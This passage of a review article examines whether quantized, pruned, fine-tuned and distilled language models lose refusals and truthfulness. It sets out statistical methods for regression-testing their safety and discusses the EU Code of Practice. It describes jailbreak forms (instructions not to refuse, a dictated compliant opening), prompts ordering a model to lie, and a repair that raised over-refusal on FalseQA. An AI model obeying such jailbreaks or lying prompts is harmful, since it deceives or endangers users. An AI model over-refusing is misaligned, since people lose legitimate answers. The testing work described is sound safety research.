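| Llama-3.1-70B | 2-bit, one large table | 97.2 | 94.8 | 93.4 | 84.0 | 75.4 |

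Most 4-bit versions stayed close to their parents. An exception was the AWQ version of Qwen2.5-14B, whose accuracy on "and" statements fell from 91.8% to 73.7%, while the GPTQ version scored 93.4%. At 2 bits, the larger Llama model lost little, but one version of the smaller model did no better than guessing on statements with "not". (The paper's text names the other 2-bit version as the worse one, which contradicts its own results.)

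On TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B's multiple-choice score (MC1) fell from 38.6% to about 36% at 4 bits and to 31.9% and 30.6% in the two 2-bit versions. But when the models wrote their own answers, the version with one large table was truthful about as often as its parent (59.7%) and informative more often (44.2%). Someone could therefore conclude that this version was less truthful than its parent or more useful, depending on whether they ran the multiple-choice or the written half of TruthfulQA.

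### Prompts that tell the model to lie

Fu and colleagues then added an instruction before each statement, either to be honest, to lie (for example, "You are a dishonest assistant that always lies"), or a neutral one. They wrote one prompt of each kind and five rewordings of each, for 18 in total. Results were fairly stable with the honest and neutral prompts, but the prompts to lie often turned correct answers into false ones.

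To find out whether the models still distinguished truth from falsehood while giving false answers, Fu and colleagues trained probes. At each layer, they recorded the activations a at the last token before the model answered "True" or "False", and fitted a simple classifier:

p(statement is true) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Here w and b are numbers that the probe learns from labeled statements. The statements covered six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and Spanish words. Each probe learned from five topics and was tested on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing facts about one topic. Accuracy rose steeply from the early to the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and then stayed near 100%. It barely changed in the 4-bit AWQ version, or when the prompt asked for lies instead of honesty.

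Quantization did slightly blur the difference between true and false statements in the activations. Fu and colleagues also compared the distance between the two groups with the spread within each, and the full-precision model separated them best. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to choose its answer. Similarly, Kadadekar's quantized models kept their refusal direction intact but refused far less often.

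Fu and colleagues found that prompts asking for lies had the same effect at full precision as after quantization, so their experiments don't show that quantization makes models more susceptible to misleading prompts. They leave that question to future work. Their abstract describes quantized models as "very susceptible" to misleading prompts, which could suggest that quantization is the cause.

"Deceptive" is also a poor description of the result. Deceiving someone means giving them a false belief, and here the person who receives the false answer has asked for it. A model that always lies on request has to identify the truth to avoid it, so an accuracy of zero would mean perfect obedience. "Instructed falsehood" would be more accurate. "Deceptive" would fit better if a company hid such an instruction in its system prompt and users asked sincere questions. Fu and colleagues suggest a subtler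 test for future work, in which the prompt mentions that some people believe a false claim and asks what the model thinks. That would measure resistance to pressure, whereas their current prompts mostly measure whether the model follows instructions.

### Quantization and pruning in larger models

In *ACE-Compression*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested truthfulness and other abilities in more than 35 versions of six models. They pruned models in two ways, each setting half the weights in the main matrices to zero. Unstructured pruning can remove any weights, while 2:4 pruning must remove two from every group of four, a pattern that some chips can process faster. The table gives MC1 scores on TruthfulQA and accuracy on Chinese exam questions and school mathematics, all in percent.

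| Model | Version | TruthfulQA | Exams | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Parent | 52.3 | 88.2 | 82.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4-bit BitsAndBytes | 52.0 | 87.7 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4-bit AWQ | 51.7 | 87.2 | 83.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4-bit GPTQ | 50.3 | 87.0 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2:4 pruning | 44.8 | 63.1 | 62.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Parent | 50.1 | 67.5 | 94.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4-bit AWQ | 46.3 | 66.6 | 94.6 |
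| Llama-3.1-70B | Unstructured pruning | 41.7 | 58.3 | 90.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2:4 pruning | 35.0 | 44.9 | 61.6 |

Quantization hardly changed Qwen2.5-32B's truthfulness. Each TruthfulQA score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so even the two-point drop with GPTQ could be due to chance. Llama-3.1-70B had the largest fall, from 50.1% to 35.0%, after 2:4 pruning. The pruned model kept 70% of its parent's TruthfulQA score, 67% of its exam score and 65% of its mathematics score, so pruning seems to have damaged the model generally rather than its honesty specifically.

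The written answers again gave the opposite result from the multiple-choice questions. After 2:4 pruning, Llama-3.1-70B chose the true option less often than its parent did, but its written answers resembled the reference answers more closely. Ning and colleagues warn against interpreting this closer resemblance as an improvement in truthfulness.

### Admitting ignorance after fine-tuning

Further training can make a model stop saying that it doesn't know. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. Afterward, the model was much more likely to invent answers to unanswerable questions. But probes trained on the original assistant's activations could still distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions in the fine-tuned model. About 60 training steps on suitable examples also restored much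 of the lost honesty. Shi and colleagues conclude that the model still recognized the limits of its knowledge but no longer expressed them. As with the quick return of refusals in s1.1-7B, the recovery is weaker evidence for this than the probe results.

Their repair method restores some weights to their values before fine-tuning. It scores each group of weights by

priority = s(honesty) × log[s(honesty) ÷ s(task)]

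where each s measures how strongly small changes to those weights affect performance on honesty examples or on the new task. The method restores weights that matter for honesty but not for the task, concentrating on the layers that fine-tuning changed most. It then adjusts them slightly to work with the rest of the model. This needs only 128 examples of each kind and takes about four minutes.

After the repair, the average F1 score for spotting unanswerable questions on five tests rose from 52.0 to 72.8, while accuracy on HotpotQA barely changed (from 30.7% to 30.3%). The F1 score rises when a model declines unanswerable questions and falls when it declines answerable ones. It can be misleading, because a model that declines every question scores 66.7 if half of them are answerable. Shi and colleagues therefore also report the gap between how often the model declines unanswerable and answerable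 questions.

The repair widened this gap on four of the tests. On the fifth, FalseQA, F1 rose from 56.5 to 68.3 but the gap shrank from 23.3 to 17.6 points. If half of FalseQA's questions are answerable, these scores imply that the model declined about 26% of the answerable ones before the repair and 71% afterward. This is the equivalent of over-refusal, but it would look like an improvement if F1 were the only measure.

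### Distillation, merging and continued pretraining

There is less evidence about other kinds of derived model. Von Rad and colleagues tested two Minitron students, whose developers removed half of Llama-3.1-8B and trained the rest with the original as teacher. The students kept 92% and 95% of the original's knowledge scores, but they scored only 21.0% and 14.2% on TruthfulQA, compared with 50.9% for the original. They also lost about half of their ability to follow instructions, so they may have failed to answer in the required form. A student made from Qwen2.5-7B by another method scored 49.7% on TruthfulQA, compared with 69.9% for the original.

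We learn little about admitting ignorance from these students or from the DeepSeek-R1 students, most of which did not have an assistant as a parent. The merging experiments described earlier mostly measured refusal, harm grading and skills, so they don't show whether a merged model admits ignorance as often as its parents. For continued pretraining, the clearest result is still the drop in English truthfulness that Li and Lee measured.

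### Honesty compared with refusal and general ability

In von Rad and colleagues' tests, retained truthfulness correlated with retained performance, but retained safety did not. Their truthfulness score includes accuracy in answering ordinary questions, so it partly measures performance itself. This makes the result weaker evidence that honesty, unlike refusal, changes with general ability. The table gives the rank correlation between retained performance and each part of the truthfulness score, calculated from the published results for the same 17 combinations of model and method.

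| Measure | Correlation with retained performance |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in answering questions | 0.92 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.83 |
| Checking factual claims | 0.40 |
| All hallucination tests, including TruthfulQA | 0.29 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | 0.30 |
| Whole truthfulness score | 0.73 |
| Safety | −0.04 |

With 17 combinations, a correlation below about 0.48 could easily be due to chance. Only question answering and TruthfulQA scores clearly rise with ability, which supports the view that TruthfulQA is largely a test of knowledge.

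Sycophancy may behave more like refusal. All 17 compressed models resisted it less than their parents did, including 4-bit models that kept nearly all their performance. With AWQ, for example, the resistance score fell from 3.7 to 2.8 for Llama and from 4.1 to 3.4 for Qwen. But von Rad and colleagues give no margins of error for these low scores, so the size of the change is uncertain.

Further training can also make a model less honest without making it less able, as it did with Li and Lee's model. A drop in general ability can therefore be a useful sign that compression has made a model less truthful, but a model may become less truthful through further training even as it gains knowledge.

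## How to test a derived model for lost safety

To learn whether a derived model is as safe as its parent, a developer has to compare the two directly. This is similar to regression testing, in which programmers rerun old tests on a new version of a program to check that nothing has broken. With chat models, some answers change for no important reason, so the test has to separate a real loss of safety from ordinary variation.

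### Setting up the comparison

The developer should first choose a margin, the largest change in a rate that they would accept. They should do this before seeing any results, because afterward it is easy to find reasons to dismiss a four-point rise. *SafeStart*, a November 2026 study covered below, uses 3 points, and Kaya uses 5. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which tests models inside programs that add extra steps around them, uses 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. The margin should be smaller for a parent that rarely fulfils harmful requests, because the same rise is then a larger proportional increase in failures.

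The prompts should include harmful requests, both plainly worded and with jailbreak text, and harmless requests, some of which should sound alarming. Without the harmless ones, a model that refuses more of everything would look safer. The developer should also keep some prompts in reserve, because an effect that stands out in a first test is often partly luck. Kaya first tried 200 jailbreak prompts, and the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B fulfilled 10.0 percentage points more of them than its parent did. On 400 new prompts, the rise was only 3.8 points and was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

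Both models then answer the same prompts with the chat template, system prompt and sampling settings that users will get. If the derived model will ship with a new template, the developer needs two comparisons. Using the old template for both models isolates the change in the weights, while using the new one for the derived model measures what users will experience. The limit on reply length should be generous, because a judge can't tell what a model would have written after the cutoff. The same program also has to score both models. When Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, the model's score on school mathematics rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

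Finally, the test needs a control, a comparison in which safety shouldn't change. For a 4-bit model, this could be an 8-bit copy. For any model, the developer can run the parent twice, changing the order of the prompts the second time. If the control shifts by more than the margin, the test is too noisy to be useful.

### Shift, churn and McNemar's test

Kaya's test of Llama-3.2-3B on 400 jailbreak prompts shows how to count the changes. The table sorts the prompts by what each model did, with counts calculated from the published results.

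| | 4-bit copy fulfils | 4-bit copy does not |
|---|---|---|
| Parent fulfils | 126 | 54 |
| Parent does not | 13 | 207 |

The parent fulfilled 180 requests and the copy 139. The two models differed on 67 prompts, so

shift = (13 − 54) ÷ 400 = −10.3 percentage points

churn = (13 + 54) ÷ 400 = 16.8%

McNemar's test uses only these 67 prompts. If quantization had no overall effect on the rate, each changed prompt would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. The question is then how often 67 tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 54 to 13:

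p = 2 × P(at least 54 heads in 67 tosses) ≈ 0.00000045

That is about one chance in two million, so luck is a very poor explanation for the drop. A split of 36 to 31 would have given the same churn but no evidence of a shift.

Using the same prompts for both models makes the test much more sensitive. The 95% interval for this shift is about ±3.9 points. With a different set of 400 prompts for each model, it would have been about ±6.7 points, because some of the difference could have come from one set being harder.

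*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends a one-sided version of the test, which checks only whether an optimized model has become worse. This version needs fewer prompts than a two-sided test to detect a loss of accuracy. A two-sided test is usually better for refusals, since a large change in either direction may be a problem.

### How many prompts a test needs

The number of prompts depends on the churn c and on the smallest shift d that the developer wants to detect. A standard approximation is

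n = (1.96 × √c + 0.84 × √(c − d²))² ÷ d²

Here 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size d. The table gives rounded results.

| Churn | To detect 5 points | To detect 3 points | To detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 | 430 | 980 |
| 10% | 310 | 870 | 1,960 |
| 20% | 620 | 1,740 | 3,920 |

Doubling the churn doubles the number of prompts needed, and halving the shift roughly quadruples it. With 100 prompts and 10% churn, a test can reliably detect only shifts of about nine points or more. Developers can estimate churn from a small pilot, but should allow for more than they find when they rerun the parent. In Kaya's tests with a compliant opening supplied, churn was 8% to 19% in the 4-bit copies, roughly twice as high as in the 8-bit copies.

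### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

A small enough test will find no significant difference between almost any two models. To claim that a derived model is as safe as its parent, a developer has to show that any shift is smaller than the margin. An equivalence test does this by testing separately whether the shift is above −m and whether it is below +m, where m is the margin. In practice, the developer calculates a 90% interval,

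d ± 1.645 × √((c − d²) ÷ n)

where d is now the observed shift, and checks that all of it lies between −m and +m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% risk of error.

Kaya's results for Llama-3.2-3B, when it was given a compliant opening for its replies, show the difference between a non-significant shift and equivalence. By the AI judge's labels, the shift was zero, with a 90% interval from −3.0 to +3.0 points, which is inside Kaya's margin of 5 points. By human labels, which covered far fewer replies, the shift was +0.7 points, with an interval from −9.1 to +10.7. Neither shift is significant, but only the judge's labels support a claim of equivalence, because the human labels are also consistent with a large change in either direction.

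A shift can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports an effect that was significant (p = 0.017) but within the two-point margin.

If only an increase in harm matters, the developer can run a non-inferiority test, which checks only that the top of the interval is below +m. This test allows any amount of improvement, so it should come with a separate test of over-refusal.

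### The August 2026 toolkit

Singh's toolkit applies equivalence testing to compressed models. It includes tables of required sample sizes, based on 1,707 published comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. Typical churn in these comparisons was about five times the typical change in accuracy. Accuracy was unchanged in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

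Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. The developers did not state a margin in advance or release the individual answers for any of them. However, of the 11 claims with enough numbers to assess, only one was clearly based on too few questions, so most of these developers had probably run large enough evaluations but left out the equivalence test.

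The sample sizes come from the formula

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × c ÷ m²

A test's difficulty is a poor guide to how many questions it needs. At a margin of 2 points and with a typical share of changed answers, GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, needs 749 questions. MMLU, an easier test of general knowledge, needs 2,164 because compressed models change more of their answers on it.

These figures are somewhat too low. Showing equivalence requires both one-sided tests to succeed. When the true shift is zero, the formula gives each test an 80% chance, so both succeed only about 60% of the time, not the 80% Singh describes. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 gives the intended 80% and raises every figure by nearly 40%. For a safety test with 10% churn, that means about 950 prompts for a margin of 3 points and 340 for a margin of 5.

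The toolkit ends with a five-line reporting standard. A developer states the margin, runs the paired test at that margin, reports churn beside the net change, compares the sample size with the required one, and releases the individual results. Singh developed the toolkit for accuracy, so its churn figures may not fit refusals, but the reporting standard applies equally well to refusals. For harmful prompts, a developer could release the labels and withhold the replies, as Kaya did.

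In Singh's other experiment, changing only the sample of text that AWQ and GPTQ used to choose the rounding reversed which method scored higher in five of eight comparisons. If refusals are equally sensitive to this choice, a safety test of one AWQ file is weak evidence about another AWQ file of the same model.

### SafeStart as a model protocol

*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of a complete test. It studies mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small subnetworks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. An operator can speed up such a model by using even fewer experts per token, which takes one line of configuration in common serving programs. The weights stay the same, but users get a model that is not quite the same as the one its developer tested.

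The main test covered seven models, each run both with its normal number of experts and with about two-thirds of that number. The researchers used 472 harmful requests in three forms: plainly worded, with an instruction not to refuse or apologize, and with an instruction that dictated the opening words of the reply. The models always picked the most likely next token. Llama Guard 3 labeled the replies, and a second classifier checked the results. Two people also labeled 587 of the replies without knowing which setting had produced each one, and they agreed on 97.3%.

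Seven models and three forms of request make 21 McNemar tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about one would be a false alarm if nothing had changed. The researchers therefore applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 21, the next smallest by 20, and so on. To claim equivalence, they required the whole 90% interval to lie within 3 points of zero.

They measured noise by running each original model four more times with the prompts in a different order. The rate of harmful replies changed by at most 2.75 points across these 84 comparisons. This is close to the 3-point margin, so a much smaller margin would have been hard to justify on this equipment.

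The table gives the change in attack success rate (ASR), in percentage points, after the reduction in experts.

| Model | Plain requests | Told not to refuse | Opening dictated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.0 | +18.4 | +6.8 |
| OLMoE | −0.6 | +9.5 | +5.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +3.4 | +6.6 | −2.3 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +6.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.0 | −4.2 | −3.6 |
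| Moonlight-16B | −4.9 | −5.3 | −0.6 |

Three models became significantly less safe when told not to refuse, but their MMLU scores fell by less than two points. A developer who tested Qwen1.5-MoE only on plain requests would have found no change in safety. Lost ability doesn't explain the drop in safety, because a 4-bit copy of the same model lost more accuracy yet became 8.5 points safer.

The human labels support the largest rise but weaken the evidence for one of the others. For Qwen1.5-MoE, people found a rise of 13.6 points in clearly harmful replies, or 17.0 points when partial answers were included. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the rise of 2.5 points in clearly harmful replies was not significant, but the rise of 4.7 points with partial answers included was significant.

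Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues chose their margin and list of tests only after running the first two models, which departs from good practice. But they set the analysis for a follow-up on 889 new requests before generating any replies. In the follow-up, the attack success rate rose by 21.4 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 10.3 in OLMoE and 5.8 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so the late choice of margin probably didn't create the effect.

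Of the 101 replies from Qwen1.5-MoE that turned harmful, 92 differed from the original at the first token. This fits the earlier finding that refusal depends heavily on a reply's opening. The researchers' remedy, also called SafeStart, uses all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply, then switches to fewer. In the follow-up, it reduced the three rises to 0.6, 0.8 and 2.6 points while keeping at least 85% of the speedup at small batch sizes.

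DeepSeek-V2-Lite failed the non-inferiority test because the interval around its 2.6-point estimate extends above 3 points. The other two models passed. However, when the prompt dictated the opening words, Ling-lite's ASR rose more with the remedy (12.5 points) than without it (6.8 points).

Running the test is cheap. One round of 1,416 requests takes minutes on a single graphics card, including the labeling.

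### Errors in the labels

Even a well-designed test can mislead if its replies are labeled incorrectly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared AI judges with people on 6,442 replies from typical jailbreak tests. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and they greatly overestimated how often the attacks worked. Kaya's judge instead underestimated harm. It marked 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies to prompts with a supplied compliant opening as harmful, while people marked 38.3%. Developers therefore can't assume that a judge's errors will overstate the harm.

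Accuracy also varies by task. The two AI judges in Kadadekar's audit agreed on 91.1% of replies to plain harmful requests but only 73.8% of answers to TruthfulQA.

If a judge makes the same errors on both models, the measured shift has the right direction but is too small:

measured shift = (share of refusals caught + share of other replies cleared − 1) × true shift

*Beyond a Single Direction* checks two methods of detecting refusals against 50 replies that its authors labeled by hand. A search for stock phrases caught 36% of refusals and never mislabeled a compliant reply, so a true 10-point fall in the refusal rate would appear as a fall of 3.6 points. Llama Guard caught 84% of refusals and correctly labeled 88% of compliant replies, so the same fall would appear as 7.2 points.

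The assumption of equal errors often fails because the change that made the derived model may also have changed how it writes. Using fewer experts produced more partial answers, and Llama Guard labeled nearly all of them harmful, which partly explains its higher figure for Qwen1.5-MoE. Phrase searches are especially vulnerable. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), their agreement with an independent judge fell to between 50% and 60% once the model's text began to break down. They sometimes count too many refusals instead of too few, as in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), where they matched human judgments on 80% of 200 replies. In Kadadekar's audit, the two ways of counting refusals differed by 65 points for one 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B.

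If people have time to check only some of the replies, they should probably check those to prompts where the judge's label changed, since McNemar's test uses only those prompts, and a random sample of the rest, to find changes the judge missed. Kaya did this, and the labelers in *SafeStart* checked both replies to every prompt whose label changed, for two models. The labelers shouldn't know which model wrote which reply.

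Random variation is another source of error. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) gave models the same prompts with five random seeds. The judge's label changed for 5% to 12% of prompts even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely token, and for 12% to 24% at temperature 1. Part of this came from the judge labeling similar replies differently, and part from tiny differences in the computer's arithmetic.

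Most deployed models sample their replies, so a test at temperature zero doesn't fully match what users get. But sampling makes individual changes even less informative. When Kaya sampled from Llama-3.2-3B twice, the two runs disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, almost as often as a run of the parent disagreed with a run of the 4-bit copy (19.4%). A developer who tests with sampling should collect several replies per prompt from each model, average the labels, and compare the averages prompt by prompt. Treating each reply as a separate prompt would make the result look more certain than it is.

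### Cheap screens

Someone who maintains dozens of derived models may want a quick way to decide which ones need the full test. Kadadekar's Refusal Template Stability Index looks for changes in how a model words its refusals. It uses four measurements: the share of refusals with the most common opening, the rate of different openings, how evenly refusals are spread among the openings, and the average length of a refusal. If φᵢ is the size of the change in measurement i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, then

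index = Σ wᵢ φᵢ

The weight wᵢ is larger for measurements that correlated more strongly with lost refusals. In builds that had lost many refusals, the remaining refusals tended to be longer and more varied.

With a cutoff of 0.10, the index flagged all ten of the dangerous or nearly dangerous builds in the audit and rated 23 of the 45 quantized builds low risk. The rate of different openings alone would have caught nine of the ten. Kadadekar chose the measurements, weights and cutoff using the same 45 builds, so these results don't show how well the index would predict danger in new builds. Recalculating the weights with each build left out in turn gave the same result, but this check kept the original measurements and cutoff.

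A much simpler rule, testing every AWQ and GPTQ build plus every GGUF build below 4 bits, does almost as well on these builds. It would flag 23 of them and also catch all ten. This rule also comes from the same data, but it requires no measurements. The index requires the model's replies to harmful prompts, so it mainly saves the work of judging them. Kadadekar presents the index as a way to choose models for testing, not as proof that the others are safe, and advises recalibrating it before using it elsewhere.

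RAS, the score by Huang and colleagues that compares related models' refusal directions, doesn't require any replies. It starts from the official release of a model family and computes the refusal direction at each layer from 11 harmless and 11 harmful prompts. It then measures how closely another model's activations point along those directions, on the harmful prompts and on jailbreak versions of them. The result is the drop in this alignment from the official release. Huang and colleagues scale the drop using five to seven related models whose ASRs they already know, so that a drop of 1 is typical of a model that fulfils most harmful requests. After a further adjustment for the model family, the score is

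RAS = 100 ÷ (1 + e^(5 × (drop − 0.75)))

The official release scores 98 whatever its own ASR, because its drop is zero. A drop of 0.75 gives a score of 50, and a drop of 1 gives 22.

RAS correlated strongly with the share of harmful requests that 18 other models did not fulfil, but the makers of some of those models had deliberately removed their refusals, and such extreme cases make a high correlation easier to reach. RAS put 127 of the 153 pairs of models in the right order, so it got about one pair in six wrong. The underlying measurement can also miss large differences in behavior. Two Llama models had nearly the same alignment on harmful prompts (0.064 and 0.074), but one fulfilled 93.9% of harmful requests and the other 28.1%.

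Scoring saves more time when there are more models to check. Scoring one Llama model took 545 seconds, including setup, compared with 572 for an ordinary test. For five models, scoring took 907 seconds and ordinary testing took 2,862. These times don't include the ordinary tests of the models used for scaling, or the time a person spends choosing which layers to use.

RAS also works only if the tester can access the model's activations and the model has the same architecture as the official release. It can't detect over-refusal. It seems particularly risky for quantized models, whose refusals can collapse while the refusal direction stays almost the same, and Huang and colleagues didn't test it on them. The full test is worth running whatever the score, and sooner if the score is low.

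### A minimum test set

No study has compared sets of tests to see which catches the most losses. The recommendations here are inferred from the evidence in this and earlier sections. Legal duties to retest, covered in the next section, may require more.

Every derived model needs a core test with harmful and harmless requests, some of each plainly worded and some with jailbreak text. For each rate the developer wants to show is unchanged, the test needs about 950 prompts, assuming 10% churn and a margin of 3 points. A developer with fewer resources could use 340 prompts and accept a margin of 5 points. The table lists what to add for each kind of change.

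| Change | Compare with | Add to the core test |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization or pruning | The full-precision parent, with a rerun or 8-bit copy as control | Replies with a compliant opening supplied, and every language users speak; repeat for each new file |
| Merging | Every model in the merge | A separate test of each safety skill, such as grading harm |
| Continued pretraining or fine-tuning | The original parent, not just the previous version | Truthfulness, unanswerable questions, and harmful requests in both the old and new languages |
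| Distillation | The student before training, and the teacher | Tests with and without the chat template, and tests for the teacher's known faults if both models share a starting point |
| Training to reason | The assistant it started from, if there was one | Ordinary factual and ethical questions, with separate labels for the reasoning and the final answer |
| New base model | The old assistant | A full safety evaluation, as for a new model |

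Comparing a derived model with the original parent matters most when a developer changes a model repeatedly. If each update were compared only with the version before it, five updates that each raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 2 points would all pass with a margin of 3 points, although together they would raise it by 10.

If other people can train the derived model further, the developer should also fine-tune a copy on harmless data, such as school mathematics, and repeat the core test. Several models in the earlier experiments were almost equally safe before such training but differed greatly in safety afterward. The developer should give the parent the same training and test, to see whether the derived model loses its safety more easily.

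## The EU rule on relying on an earlier model's assessment

In July 2025, the European Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted, covers only the most capable models.

The Act calls the dangers of such models systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms specific to the most advanced capabilities. The chapter names four that every developer must consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful people. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. According to CSET (2025), a research center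 at Georgetown University, GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were already in this class. The drafters assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the full text.

### Conditions for relying on an earlier assessment

Appendix 2 of the chapter lets a developer skip some duties for a model that is about as safe as an earlier one. The comparison covers one systemic risk at a time, so a model could qualify on cyberattack risk but not on manipulation risk.

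The earlier model must qualify as a "safe reference model". Normally, the developer must have put it through the Code's full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. A model that was on the market before the chapter came out can qualify without that assessment. In both cases, the developer must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safety measures, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk unacceptable. Under the Code, developers are presumed to know enough about their own models. To use another company's model, a developer needs all the information required to assess it from scratch, including its weights.

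The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

1. After looking for risks, the developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
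3. There are "no known differences" in capabilities, propensities (behavioral tendencies) or safety mitigations that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that it has materially increased.

For the second and third conditions, the developer must also leave a wide enough safety margin to allow for measurement errors and missing information.

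### What the status changes

| Usual duty | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
|---|---|
| Have independent outside experts evaluate the model | Not required |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release | Not required |
| Update the report to the AI Office at least every six months, for the company's most capable models | Not required if the model has the status for every systemic risk identified |
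| Publish a summary of the report, where this helps to assess or reduce the risk | Not required |
| Publish a summary of the company's overall safety framework, on the same condition | Not required if all the company's models have the status |

The developer still has to write a report for the AI Office that explains how both models meet their conditions. The developer doesn't have to publish even a summary of the report, so outsiders might never see that explanation.

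If the reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence shows that its risk is unacceptable, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference or complete everything it skipped. Appendix 2 doesn't require the developer to withdraw the newer model during those six months, though other parts of the Code might if the risk is no longer acceptable.

### A quantized copy of an assessed model

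Suppose a company has fully assessed a model and wants to release a 4-bit copy. The copy scores 69% on a test of general ability, compared with 70% for its parent, and 40% on a test of hacking skills, compared with 41%. The parent complied with 4 of 200 requests for help with cyberattacks. The copy would comply with 12, but the company hasn't run this test on it.

The first condition depends partly on how the company releases the copy, because the chapter lists release and distribution strategies among the sources of systemic risk. If the parent was available only through the company's servers but anyone can download the copy, the company might have to consider new scenarios, such as attackers using the model where nobody can monitor them. If both are released the same way, the scenarios are probably the same.

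The copy meets the second condition because its benchmark scores are slightly lower. But the audits of quantized models showed that such scores are poor evidence about refusals, and following the Code's testing rules closely may make them less informative still. If a model refuses to attempt a hacking test, its score will understate its skill, so the Code tells developers to give their evaluation teams the resources to find and fix such refusals. Once evaluators have removed the effect of refusals from a benchmark, its scores can't show that a copy refuses less.

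Lost refusals therefore matter only under the third condition. The Code lists training a model to refuse as an example of a safety mitigation, so losing refusals is clearly relevant. But the company doesn't know about the loss, and the condition doesn't itself require a test that would reveal it. A regulator could argue that published cases of quantized models losing their refusals are "other reasonable grounds" for concern. The company could answer that many 4-bit copies refuse about as often as their parents. The text doesn't settle whether a general risk of this kind counts as reasonable grounds.

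The rule is even less clear about resistance to further training. The chapter lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a source of risk, but groups it with a model's affordances (its configuration and the conditions in which people use it), which the third condition doesn't include. If a copy refuses normally but loses its refusals more easily than its parent, it could fail only under "other reasonable grounds" or because its safety mitigations are weaker.

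The company might not need Appendix 2. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat anything a company does to its own model after pretraining starts, including quantization, distillation and merging, as part of the same model's life. The company must then keep assessing that model, but it needn't repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". If it has reasonable grounds to believe that a deliberate change has materially undermined its case for the model's safety, it must update its report, and it must complete a new full assessment before release. Because this depends on what the company knows, a company that hasn't tested the copy's refusals may see no reason to repeat the old tests.

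### The case for the rule

One reply is that the Code concerns risks from advanced capabilities and isn't meant to catch every lost refusal, so it makes sense to check first whether the new model is more capable. A model that can't help an expert build a biological weapon doesn't gain that ability when it stops refusing. Without a rule like this, developers would have to pay outside experts to evaluate many models that add little danger.

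The strength of this reply depends on why the company considered the parent safe. If the parent lacked a dangerous ability, a slightly weaker copy almost certainly lacks it too, and its refusals hardly matter. But if the parent had the ability and the company relied on refusals to keep people from using it, the copy's lower score does little to show that the copy is safe. In the example, the copy keeps nearly all of its parent's hacking skill but complies with three times as many requests for help with attacks.

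The Code's other requirements reduce this problem. Developers must run lighter tests at chosen points throughout a model's life and monitor it after release. Their safety mitigations must withstand jailbreaks and attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. In a full assessment, the more a developer's safety case depends on a mitigation, the more thoroughly the developer must test it. If a model qualifies as "similarly safe", its developer doesn't have to involve outside evaluators but must still do this internal testing.

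The safety margin also helps, but it only adds allowance for things the company has measured or considered. If the company has tested only ability, reading the scores more cautiously won't reveal a change in refusals. A paired refusal test, like the one described in the previous section, would fill this gap with little extra work. Samwald and colleagues also state that following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a company that meets all three conditions on paper could still face questions from the AI Office.

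### When another company modifies the model

Many people who compress or fine-tune a model didn't develop it. The Code's duties concern providers, the companies legally responsible for putting a model on the EU market. The Commission's guidelines say that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of when this has happened, they give a threshold:

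computation used for the modification > ⅓ × computation used to train the original

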